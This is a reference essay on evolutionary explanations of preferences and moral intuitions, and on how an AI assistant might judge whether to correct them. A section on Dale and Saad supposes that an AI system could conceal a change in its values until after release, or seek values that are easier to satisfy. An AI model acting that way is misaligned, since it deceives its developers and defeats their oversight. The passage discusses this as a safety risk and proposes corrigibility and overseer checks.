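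Depression after childbirth shows why the worry is reasonable. According to Li and colleagues, one hypothesis is that it results from a mismatch, because modern mothers often lack the help from relatives, sunshine and exercise that ancestral mothers had. Another is that it is an adaptation that leads a mother to invest less in a child when conditions are bad. Both hypotheses predict more depression among mothers without support. The correlations so far fit both, so they don't show whether the mechanism is misfiring or doing what it evolved to do.

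Lloyd and colleagues reply that a "just-so story" is only a hypothesis that nobody has tested yet, as every hypothesis is at first. This defends new hypotheses better than old ones that people keep repeating without testing. Some may be impossible to test, because evidence about the distant past may no longer exist.

Costello and colleagues recommend asking whether a hypothesis could still be true if its prediction failed, because if it could, the prediction was not a real test. Their main example is the idea that women seek a reliable partner for the long term but are drawn to men with "good genes" when they are most fertile. This idea predicts that women's preference for masculine men rises around ovulation. Early studies found such a shift. A later study that followed 584 women found no link between fertility and a preference for masculine faces. Another, which used hormone tests on 157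 women, found that they rated men in general as more attractive when fertile, not masculine men in particular. Some of the researchers who had proposed the idea concluded that the early claims were "too bullish".

The example shows that researchers can test a specific evolutionary claim and give it up, but also that a mistaken claim can look well supported for a long time. An assistant built on the early studies would have attributed to its female users changes in desire that most of them probably never had.

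Critics can accept all this and still object to the broader theory. *Components of Evolutionary Psychology are Falsifiable*, a commentary on Costello and colleagues, argues that evolutionary psychologists protect their core assumptions by revising the hypotheses around them, and that an account of how a behaviour develops will always be more useful than an account of how it evolved. Costello and colleagues accept the first point but regard such revision as normal science. They add that evolution makes the underlying mechanism universal, while behaviour varies with the surroundings. That could be true of the endowment effect, but someone could also use it to explain any result among the Hadza. The revised claim is worth testing only if it specifies in advance which conditions produce the effect.

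One way to test such claims is to compare people of similar ancestry who live in different environments, as Apicella and colleagues did. *Divergent biological consequences of APOE isoforms across industrialized and non-industrial environments* applies this approach to genes. It uses data from the Turkana of Kenya and the Orang Asli of Malaysia, whose communities range from remote subsistence to city life, to test whether the effects of a gene's variants depend on way of life. Comparisons like these give stronger evidence than comparing, say, Hadza camps with American students, who differ in many other ways.

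*Mind the gap* measures mismatch in individuals instead. It develops a scale for how far someone's lifestyle departs from ancestral conditions and relates it to health and wellbeing. Such a correlation could arise because poverty, for example, causes both the lifestyle and the poor health. An experiment that changes one feature of the environment, like the one that added white borders to solar panels, gives better evidence about the cause.

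Favoring developmental explanations over evolutionary ones, as the commentary does, seems right for impatience, because a record of broken promises is more informative than any theory of ancestral conditions. It seems too strong for sugar, where the evolutionary account explains why people everywhere find the same foods hard to resist. In both cases, past benefit is the hardest of the four requirements to establish. Present harm is the easiest, because an assistant can find out whether a user regrets eating biscuits without knowing why a taste for sugar evolved.

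## Does an evolutionary explanation discredit a moral intuition?

If a user regrets eating biscuits, an assistant can use that regret to judge the user's taste for sugar. People rarely have such regrets about their moral intuitions. Someone who feels that a cruel man deserves to suffer, even if his suffering helps nobody, may stand by that feeling for life. Some philosophers argue that the feeling's evolutionary origin discredits it even if the person never regrets it.

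### The argument step by step

Dale and Saad explain the argument with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does in fact grow wild there. But the pill would have given you the belief either way, so until you look it up you have no good reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill:

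1. Natural selection shaped the intuition.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth, so it would have produced the intuition whether or not the intuition was correct.
3. The intuition is therefore unjustified.

The argument can be local, directed at particular moral intuitions, or global, directed at all of them. Joyce's version is global. He claims that people have an innate capacity for moral judgment, which evolved because it helped them cooperate. He argues that our moral judgments lose their justification if we can explain this capacity without mentioning any moral truths.

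Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defends the first premise by comparing the judgments people make with ones they could have made. Almost everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. Creatures that preferred strangers to their children and punished anyone who did them a favour would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to treat grooming or shared food as calling for help in return. Street thinks selection shaped simple feelings of attraction and repulsion rather than whole moral judgments, and that these feelings then influenced what people came to believe. If humans had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different.

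Street admits that the details are speculative, so the premise is much safer when applied to a broad tendency, such as favouring one's children, than to a specific verdict, such as refusing to sell a dead parent's letters.

The hiker's fear helps to test the second premise. Noticing snakes was useful because snakes bit the people who failed to notice them, so this explanation works only if there were snakes. Believing that parents should feed their children was useful because people who believed it fed their children, and more of the children survived. That explanation works whether or not the belief is true. Street prefers this account to one in which our ancestors did better because they grasped moral truths. It assumes less and also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

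The premise looks weaker if moral facts are ordinary facts, for example about what allows people to live together, because selection could have favoured people who noticed them. Street answers that this only postpones the problem, because we would still have to use our evolved judgments to decide which ordinary facts are the moral ones.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, grants the evolutionary story and asks why it should make us give up our moral beliefs. One possible answer is that we need a good reason to think a belief is true, and this reason must not rely on any of the beliefs in question. But our senses fail this test too. If we set aside everything we have learned by seeing, hearing and touching, we have no reason left to trust our senses, and we also lose the evidence for evolution. Another possible answer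 is that the evolutionary story gives us a reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken. To show this, we would have to know that the beliefs selection favours differ from the true ones, which we can't know without some idea of which moral beliefs are true.

Vavova's objection is strong against a demand to abandon all our moral beliefs at once, but weaker against an attack on a single intuition, because we can then use our other moral beliefs to judge that intuition.

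### Arguments against particular intuitions

The best-known local argument, by the psychologist Joshua Greene, is about rule-based judgments. To save five people from a runaway trolley, most people would divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but most would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. In experiments that Greene and colleagues published in 2009, about three in ten participants approved of pushing the man by hand, while about six in ten approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Few people believe on reflection that using a switch instead of one's hands makes a moral difference.

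Greene compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. One automatic reaction, alarm at personal violence, works well in familiar situations, but Greene argues that we should trust such reactions less when a problem is new to us. Since these reactions support many rule-based judgments, he concludes that those judgments are less justified than ones based on consequences. Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, likewise defends utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible, against the objection that it clashes with common moral intuitions. He argues that the objection fails once we understand how far those intuitions depend on heuristics.

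Isaac Wiegman limits his argument to retribution, the idea that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it. Anger makes revenge seem worthwhile whatever it achieves. Wiegman argues that if anger evolved to do this because revenge had useful effects, the feeling is poor evidence that punishment has value apart from its effects.

The philosopher Selim Berker objected that the science contributes little to arguments like Greene's. The belief that muscular force is morally irrelevant is what discredits the reaction to the footbridge case, and that belief is itself a moral judgment. The experiments are still useful because they show what people are reacting to, which people often do not know. But someone who thought that force mattered morally could accept all the data and keep the intuition.

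Guy Kahane raised a more general problem in 2011. A utilitarian who dismisses retribution because of its evolutionary origin still has to believe that suffering is bad. That belief has an even simpler evolutionary explanation, since a creature that enjoyed injury would have left few offspring. If the argument discredits retribution, it also discredits the belief that the utilitarian wanted to use to correct the retributive intuition.

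Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied in 2012 that selection can't easily explain the principle of equal concern for everyone, so an evolutionary explanation doesn't discredit it. Kahane answered in 2014 that the principle requires us to promote everyone's good equally without specifying what is good for anyone. If we can no longer assume that pain is bad, equal concern gives us nothing to promote.

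A local argument therefore succeeds only if it identifies a fault that the targeted intuition has and other intuitions lack. Sensitivity to something the person considers irrelevant may be such a fault, as the switch and trapdoor cases suggest. An evolutionary origin is not, because our concern for others has one too.

### If values depend on our attitudes

Street argues that moral realists, who think some moral truths hold whatever anyone feels or believes, face a dilemma. If selection had nothing to do with these truths, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck. Careful thought would not correct our values, because it tests some moral judgments against others, and selection has influenced them all. If realists instead claim that selection led us towards the truth, they are proposing a scientific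 explanation, and Street argues that a simpler one is better: parents who felt they should feed their children left more descendants.

Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what people value. She does not conclude that our values are unjustified. According to one such view, a person has a reason if they would still judge it to be a reason after testing all their value judgments against each other and the facts. Selection helped supply their starting attitudes, but on this view it could not have led those attitudes away from the truth, because no moral truth existed apart from attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody thinks the history of table manners could show that we are all wrong about them, because our attitudes determine what good manners are.

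People can still make mistakes on this view. Someone who believes that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if the belief would not survive a comparison with everything else they value. Street extends the view to pain. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. Street thinks it implausible that such a patient still has a reason to stop the sensation, which suggests that pain is bad partly because of how creatures react to it.

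Realists can reply that even if pain is bad only because creatures dislike it, its badness doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about value. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. Roughly, if pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad, then selection has given us many true beliefs. If not, our moral beliefs are probably mostly wrong, and realists should accept that. This shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it doesn't establish which of the two cases we are in.

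An assistant that serves its user's values doesn't need to settle much of this dispute, but evolutionary facts can still matter. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up the belief after learning certain facts about how it evolved. If value depends on what people would accept when fully informed, those facts are evidence against this person's belief, but not against the same belief in someone who would still hold it after learning them. The assistant must therefore know how the user would respond to learning about a belief's origin to know what that origin implies.

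### Moral rules outside their usual cases

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that many moral rules are heuristics, and that they misfire in cases where the reason for them doesn't apply. This criticism applies whether a rule comes from evolution or from upbringing.

One of Sunstein's examples is a study by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car, which nearly doubled their risk. When the choice did not involve a safety device that could kill, people preferred a 1.01 per cent risk to a 2 per cent risk. Sunstein suggests that those who chose the first car were following a rule against rewarding betrayal,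 which makes sense for babysitters and security guards but not for airbags.

In another example, two companies each have ten million customers. One knows that its product will kill ten of them. The other knows that its product gives each customer a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Either could remove the danger for $100 million. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases, but Sunstein predicted, without testing it, that people would punish the first company more severely. He argues that people rightly condemn those who knowingly cause deaths but apply this rule too widely, since governments also know that new roads will kill some drivers.

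Critics replied that we can't call a verdict a misfire without a moral theory that says what the right verdict would have been. The airbag is a relatively easy case because the buyer wants to survive and can see that the choice makes survival less likely. In most moral cases, people don't agree on the aim. Sunstein tried to rely only on the modest assumption that consequences matter. The legal scholar Matthew Adler pointed out that this isn't enough, because someone can agree that consequences matter and still think that desert matters more. To show that this person is wrong, Sunstein would need to assume that consequences can outweigh desert, which is the point in dispute.

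In *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, Mikhail (2005) objects that Sunstein has a theory of moral errors but no theory of how people judge correctly. Mikhail also defends studying intuitions about strange cases like the footbridge, which Sunstein distrusts. He argues that researchers throughout the cognitive sciences use unfamiliar examples to learn how the mind works.

In *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005), Ilana Ritov argues that some moral rules are not heuristics. A rule may begin as an automatic reaction, but people can later maintain it deliberately. A doctor who recoils at the thought of killing a patient may also have considered the arguments for euthanasia and rejected them. An assistant that knew only about the recoil would underestimate how firmly the doctor held the rule.

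In *Do normative standards advance our understanding of moral judgment?* (2005), David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann propose judging people by subjective rationality, which means asking whether their verdicts depend on things they themselves consider irrelevant. Sunstein objected that a person who never feels embarrassed by an intuition may still be wrong. That is true, but an assistant using this standard would at least not have to impose a moral theory on its user. It could point out that the user's answer to a trolley problem changed when a switch replaced a push, and let the user decide whether the difference matters.

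### Sibling incest without children

In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about a story in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience and keep it secret, and it brings them closer. Only 20 per cent of the students thought this was acceptable. Many of the others mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, then dropped these reasons when the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled them out, but still said that it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

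Selection had a clear reason to favour an aversion to incest. Suppose that one parent of a brother and sister carries a single copy of a gene that causes a serious disease only in people with two copies. The chance that both siblings inherit it and both pass it on to a child is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

If the sister instead has a child with an unrelated man, and 1 man in 100 carries the gene, the child's chance of getting two copies is ½ × ½ × 1/100 × ½, or 1 in 800. In this example, a child she has with her brother is 50 times as likely to have the disease.

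People cannot see who shares their genes, so the aversion has to depend on other cues. The anthropologist Edward Westermarck suggested in 1891 that people become sexually averse to those they live with in early childhood. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tested this in a 2007 study of about 600 people. Having seen one's mother care for a sibling as a newborn predicted disgust at the idea of sex with that sibling. Younger siblings could not have seen this, and for them the number of years the two had lived together predicted disgust. The same cues predicted how willing people were to help their siblings.

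In an earlier survey, the same researchers found that people who had lived longer with an opposite-sex sibling judged incest between other siblings more harshly, whether or not they were genetically related to their own sibling. The result is a correlation, and people without siblings condemn incest too. But if the link is causal, how harshly someone judges Julie and Mark depends partly on who lived in that person's childhood home. Most people would consider this irrelevant, so by Pizarro and Uhlmann's standard it counts against the strength of their condemnation.

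However, people may condemn Julie and Mark for ordinary reasons. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported in 2015 that many participants did not believe the story's assurance that no harm would follow. Others cited a moral rule that did not depend on harm. After the researchers took both groups into account, almost nobody was dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later replied that endorsing a reason on a questionnaire does not show that someone's judgment is based on it. In their experiments, many people who endorsed a principle could not state it unprompted or did not apply it consistently.

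Both sides could be partly right, because the debunking argument weakens some people's objections but not others'. Some people reject the story's assurances because contraception fails and secrets come out. An evolutionary explanation of disgust doesn't address their worry, which is about the siblings' future. Others would object even if they were certain that nobody would be harmed, and could say only that the act disgusts them. The research on kin detection gives them a reason to doubt that their disgust is a response to any wrong. That research would not affect the objection of someone who sincerely believed that incest violates what siblings owe each other.

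Sunstein also mentions that a flat prohibition may protect people from coercion within families better than a rule that lets relatives judge whether their own case is harmless. This is a good reason to keep the taboo, but it doesn't show that Julie and Mark wronged anyone.

### Punishment that deters nobody

Someone who punishes purely to deter should care about how likely offenders are to be caught. If polluters escape half the time, a fine of $2 million has the same expected cost to them as a certain fine of $1 million. In 2000, Sunstein and colleagues gave participants cases of wrongdoing and varied the stated chance of detection, which made no difference to the damages they awarded. In a second experiment, most participants rejected adjusting penalties for the chance of detection.

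Other experiments support the same conclusion. Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson found in 2002 that people said they supported deterrence but gave sentences that depended mainly on how serious the crime was. In a 1993 study by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov, a fine would lead a company either to make safer products or to stop making a product that was safer than the alternatives. Most participants, including a group of judges, set the same fine in both cases.

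These participants might have been confused about incentives, so a 2014 study by Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr is especially informative. People could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated them or another player unfairly. In some rounds, the offender would never learn of the punishment, so the punishment could not teach or deter anyone. Many people paid anyway. Participants' stated desire for retribution did not predict how much hidden punishment they used. An assistant that asked its user about revenge might therefore get a sincere but misleading answer.

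The economist Robert Frank uses an example to show how a taste for revenge could have evolved as a deterrent. Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith wants. If Smith steals it, Jones can recover it by going to court, which would cost him $300 in lost earnings. If Smith thinks Jones will act on that calculation and let the matter drop, he steals the briefcase. If Smith knows that Jones would be furious and go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and Jones never loses the $300. The anger protects Jones only because he would act on it even at a loss. Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak developed a related account in 2013, in which revenge evolved to deter harm and forgiveness to preserve valuable relationships.

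If this account is right, we should expect people to feel that offenders deserve to suffer even when punishment will deter nobody and, as Wiegman points out, whether or not anyone does deserve to suffer. People who value punishment only for its effects therefore have a good reason to distrust the feeling in cases like hidden punishment. But a committed retributivist can answer, as Kahane would predict, that the belief that suffering is bad has an equally good evolutionary explanation.

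The retributive intuition also combines the belief that the guilty should suffer with two limits on punishment: we must not punish the innocent, and we must not punish the guilty too severely. A theory based only on deterrence could justify framing an innocent person if everyone believed the charge. Someone could stop believing that the guilty should suffer and still keep both limits, but an assistant that treated the whole intuition as an outdated deterrent would lose them.

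### What debunking could do to an AI system

Dale and Saad identify three ways debunking arguments could affect efforts to give an AI system the right values. They do not assume that the arguments are sound.

Evolutionary arguments against moral beliefs could undermine the choice of values for an AI system. Suppose an engineer's values are correct, but misleading evidence convinces her that their evolutionary origin discredits them. It seems wrong for her to build them into a powerful system anyway. Telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't solve the problem, because her choice of that instruction also rests on a moral judgment. Dale and Saad consider such global arguments, which target all moral beliefs, the least plausible, but a local argument against a particular belief could also cause problems. If it discredited the belief that humans matter more than AI systems,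 designers might have to work out how much each matters before deciding what the system should do.

Debunking arguments could also constrain the choice of values. A system that serves human preferences might have to take these arguments into account because people want it to consider the best evidence. If designers instead choose values by combining many people's preferences, an argument against prejudice towards outsiders could affect whose preferences they include.

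Finally, the arguments could change a system's values after its release. A system trained without them might encounter them later and respond in ways nobody had tested. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the relevant facts from the training data, because they are scattered through it and a capable system could rediscover them. The system might even notice the gap and infer that its developers were hiding a good reason to change its values.

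Training a system to accept only good debunking arguments also has risks. The system might learn to reject prejudice against animals because it comes from tribal feeling, and then reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might conceal a change of values until after its release. It might also look for arguments for replacing its values with ones that are easier to satisfy.

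Dale and Saad find that none of the main training methods solves the problem alone.

| Method | How the system learns | Difficulty with debunking arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Copies what people do | Experts disagree about the right response, and there are too few examples to copy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Infers values from behaviour | Values learned correctly could still change when the system meets a new argument |
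| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Produces what people rate highly | Raters without special training may respond badly to the arguments themselves |
| Iterated amplification and distillation | Copies of a model solve parts of a task, and a new model learns from the result | The philosophical questions depend on each other, so they are hard to divide into parts |

For imitation learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, they suggest training the system to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action. For the other two methods, they suggest adding an unspecified technique that keeps the system open to correction. They also recommend that a system err towards changing its values too little, because a wrong response to debunking arguments could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct response would not make a dangerous system safe. People can also correct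 a system that changed too little, provided it lets them.

Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. Their toy example, from 2024, uses three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned as a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show them invented evidence that selection had produced the belief that early death is bad, with no connection to any moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person, who does not exist, in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would block the killing.

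If each of the parliament's three members had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly voting to kill, and their errors were independent, all three would do so only once in 1,000 votes. But copies of one model may share weaknesses. If a single flaw misled all three in 5 per cent of cases, the parliament would vote to kill at least that often, however different its members seemed. Requiring all three to agree would also block some good proposals. If each member independently approved a good proposal 90 per cent of the time, the parliament would pass it only 73 per cent of the time.

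Dale and Saad accept that a parliament will often fail to act and so is unsuitable for motorway driving, where hesitation can kill. They present the parliament as a proposal to test and report no experiments. It is better suited to preventing sudden changes than to correcting old mistakes. If every member had learned the same prejudice from human data, the parliament would act on it without dissent. Human overseers could replace the members, but they would first have to recognise the prejudice as a mistake, and they might share it.

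## When to correct an apparent preference and when to preserve it

Writers have proposed several tests that could help overseers decide whether an attitude is a prejudice or a value. Most of these tests come from debates about other topics, such as reforming old institutions or improving the human body.

An assistant can correct its own records by no longer treating the hiker's jump as evidence of a dislike of ropes, or it can correct the hiker by trying to stop the jumping. It can usually undo a change to its records, so it needs better grounds for changing the hiker.

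### Finding out what a rule is for

In 1929, the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) quotes Chesterton's advice to keep the fence until the reformer has found out what it is for.

Chesterton's rule is good advice about the steps for preparing bitter cassava. But if nobody can discover the purpose of a habit, the rule would protect it forever, even if it never had one. The rule is also little help with things that people want for their own sake. An assistant should understand a preference before correcting it, but understanding it is not a reason to correct it. For example, knowing how attachment to dead relatives evolved gives an assistant no reason to sell a dead parent's letters.

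Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, apply similar reasoning to proposals for enhancing people, for example with drugs. If a change would be an improvement, they ask, why have people not already evolved that way? They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Conditions have changed.** Fast-clotting blood helped ancestors who often suffered wounds. Wounds are now rarer, so the danger of unwanted clots matters more, and low-dose aspirin can be beneficial.
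- **People's aims differ from what selection favours.** Selection would not have given people an easy way to switch off reproduction, but many people want one.
- **Selection could not get there.** A small appendix becomes infected more easily than a large one, so selection cannot shrink it away in small steps, even if people would be better off without it. Useful changes can also spread very slowly. A gene variant that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 230,000 years to go from one person in 10,000 to half the population.

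Anyone who justifies a change by saying that we value different things from what evolution selected for must also identify how the change would have disadvantaged our ancestors. Suppose a drug makes people more compassionate. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that unusually compassionate ancestors would have made less credible threats, spared enemies who later came back, and helped people who never repaid them. A society might welcome all of these effects, so the drug passes the test. If nobody could identify any such disadvantage, that would suggest the drug did something nobody had understood.

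Changed conditions would be a good reason to remove the hiker's jump in Ireland, but there may be no good reason to remove it in Arizona.

However, the test assumes that we know what counts as an improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg list traits that might be good for individuals or for society, and say that other lists would serve their argument just as well. An assistant that is still learning what its user values has no such list. It can use the test to recognize that a change may have hidden drawbacks, but not to determine whether the user would call the change an improvement.

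### Considering the opposite change

People often prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had and 5.7 per cent chose what the other group had. In the other group, the figures were 58.3 and 5.8 per cent.

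Bostrom and Ord suggest detecting this bias by considering the opposite change. Someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would make the world worse should ask whether lowering it would make the world better. If both changes seem bad, the person needs to explain why the present level is best, because few things are at a level where a small change in either direction would make matters worse.

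Sometimes there is a good explanation for preferring the current state. Selection has probably kept the human heart close to the best size for the body. Making everyone four inches taller would require new clothes, vehicles and buildings, with no obvious benefit to justify them.

Another version of the test deals with the drawbacks of changing. Suppose a poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence, and people take a gene therapy that permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison disappears. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stop intelligence from rising, which suggests that raising it would have been a good idea even before the poisoning. Similarly, suppose hay fever tablets made the hiker jumpier and breathing exercises cancelled the effect. An assistant could ask whether the hiker would give up the exercises when the hay fever season ended. A hiker who would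 keep doing them probably wants to be calmer now.

The test applies only to quantities that can go up or down, and only to judgments about consequences. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is less decisive about very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they overlooked a way to provide the explanation it requires.

The reversal test, which suspects bias when someone rejects a change in either direction, works especially badly for ends. Suppose a mother gives her daughter's good five times the weight of another child's. If she gave it four times the weight, she would sometimes help the other child when she now thinks she should help her daughter. If she gave it six times the weight, she would sometimes help her daughter when she now thinks she should help the other child. She therefore rejects both changes, but a mother who started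 at three or thirty times the weight would also reject a change in either direction. People judge a change in their values by the values they already have, so rejecting both directions is not a sign of bias here.

### Asking what an informed person would want

Reflective endorsement addresses this difficulty by letting people judge their own attitudes after learning where those attitudes come from and what they lead to. The simplest cases involve a single missing fact. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, and calls this want Fred's volition. A forum post co-written by crazy88 gives a more urgent case, in which someone is about to drink bleach, thinking it is water.

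Yudkowsky's comment on crazy88's post outlines how an AI system could handle the bleach example. The system would model how the person makes decisions, replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and work out what they would then choose. In the hiker's case, the system would predict that someone who knew about the rope would walk on. But it must first separate the person's beliefs from their wants, which it cannot do from behaviour alone.

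Yudkowsky grades predictions of what a person would want if they knew more by their distance from what the person wants now. At a short distance, a hypothetical person named Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people helping each other should stop at the short distance, because they guess badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision.

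Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a powerful AI system. He compares such a system to a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred insists. He sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. An assistant that plans walks is more like a friend than a genie, but it becomes more like the genie as it gains the power to do things its user cannot undo.

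Reflection can also reveal conflicts between a person's own attitudes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

### Extrapolating everyone at once

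Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to the whole of humanity. An AI system would predict everyone's informed wishes and act where they agreed. The strength of the wishes matters as well as their number, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that the system should leave people alone where they would not agree. For example, it should prevent human extinction but not choose everyone's pizza toppings.

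Nobody can carry out this proposal now. Arbital calls it far too difficult for a first attempt at building a very capable AI system, and according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered it obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. But one part is useful on a much smaller scale. Yudkowsky wants the system to need more confidence in a distant prediction to act on it than to hold back because of it. For example, if there is an 80 per cent chance that our much wiser successors will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can yet understand, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

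More fundamentally, reflection may not lead to a single answer. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that what people learn first can affect how they interpret everything else. Suppose the owner of the letters reads two memoirs, one by a woman who sold her father's letters and felt free, and one by a man who sold his and never forgave himself. If the owner trusts whichever book comes first and reads the other with suspicion, the order of the books will determine whether the informed owner wants to sell the letters or keep them.

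Asking people afterwards whether they reflected in the right way does not solve this. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might regard the book as brainwashing, but would call it an awakening after reading it. Victims of brainwashing could also be grateful for it, so a person's later approval is weak evidence that the process was good.

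The philosopher David Sobel raised a related objection in 1994 that a person's informed selves at different times of life may give conflicting advice. crazy88's post suggests simulating many versions of the person and letting them vote and trade with one another. The result might be accurate enough for an AI system that only needs to know roughly what the person values, but someone must still decide which versions get a vote.

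Carlsmith allows that the different paths may lead to many of the same conclusions. For example, few people would end up wanting to eat bricks, whatever they read first. An assistant can give more weight to conclusions that its user reaches by several routes. It can also explain the facts in a different order on another day to see whether the user's answer changes. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An assistant could point out that these preferences are circular and ask what the person wants now. If the answer depends heavily on the explanation, the assistant can offer all three toppings, or let the person choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

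### Letting the response grow with the stakes

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* adds that intervention should get stronger as the stakes rise. Dearnaley observes that societies let people do as they like when little is at stake, but turn to warning labels, nudges, nagging and shame when more is. Most people want some of this intervention, because they like sugar and fat but also want to live. If an evolved value does serious harm under modern conditions and has no easy fix, Dearnaley would have AI systems discuss with people what they would want on reflection.

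The rule works well for sugar because nearly everyone wants to live longer. It works less well when the correction could also harm the person greatly. Someone who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds may die without it, but may consider receiving one worse than death. High stakes are always a reason to find out more, but whether they justify pushing harder depends on whether wrongly preserving the preference would be worse than wrongly correcting it.

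### Four questions

The following sequence is this reference's own synthesis of these tests, and none of the authors above proposes it.

1. **Is it a belief, a threshold or an end?** A belief can be false, and an assistant can often check it. A threshold determines how much evidence it takes to trigger a response. An end is something the person wants for its own sake.
2. **Do the old costs still hold?** Here the assistant finds out what the preference was for and whether the answer has changed. A threshold may be out of date if one kind of error now does less harm than before. An end does not need a use, so for ends this question can only reveal side effects of a change.
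3. **Who is harmed now?** If only the user is harmed, the user's own standards decide what counts as harm. If other people are, the user's approval cannot settle the matter.
4. **Does the person disown it once informed?** The assistant explains the causes and effects of the preference, on more than one occasion and in more than one order, and listens to the answer.

The questions come in this order because the early ones take little effort to answer and can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, a hiker who mistakes a rope for a snake only needs to be told that it is a rope, so there is no need to discuss how the fear of snakes evolved.

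### How sure the assistant should be

After all four questions, the assistant may still be unsure whether a preference is a bias or a value. The formula for the hiker's jump applies to this choice too. Let p be the probability that the preference is a bias, and let L be the harm that each mistake would do. The assistant should correct the preference only if

p > L(value lost) / [L(value lost) + L(bias kept)]

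If losing a value is nine times worse than keeping a bias, p must exceed 9/10, or 0.9.

Losing a value is likely to be worse than keeping a bias in many cases, because an assistant that keeps a bias can correct it later, but someone who has lost a value may no longer want it back. In other cases, keeping the bias is worse. A diver affected by nitrogen at depth may feel wonderful and want to go deeper. If ignoring this bias is nine times as bad as spoiling a dive with a false alarm, a dive computer should sound the alarm whenever p, the probability that the diver's preference is a bias, exceeds 0.1.

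The threshold also depends on the kind of help. In the table, an uncorrected bias causes a loss of 1 unit, and each kind of help would remove the bias if there was one.

| Kind of help | Loss if the preference was really a value | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the preference for good | 9 | 0.90 |
| A trial that the user can end at any time | 1 | 0.50 |
| A piece of information that the user can ignore | 0.1 | 0.09 |

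An assistant that thought a preference 60 per cent likely to be a bias should therefore not try to remove it permanently, but it could suggest a trial or mention a relevant fact. Information often changes nothing. If it helped only a third of the people who had the bias, p would have to exceed about 0.23 to justify offering it.

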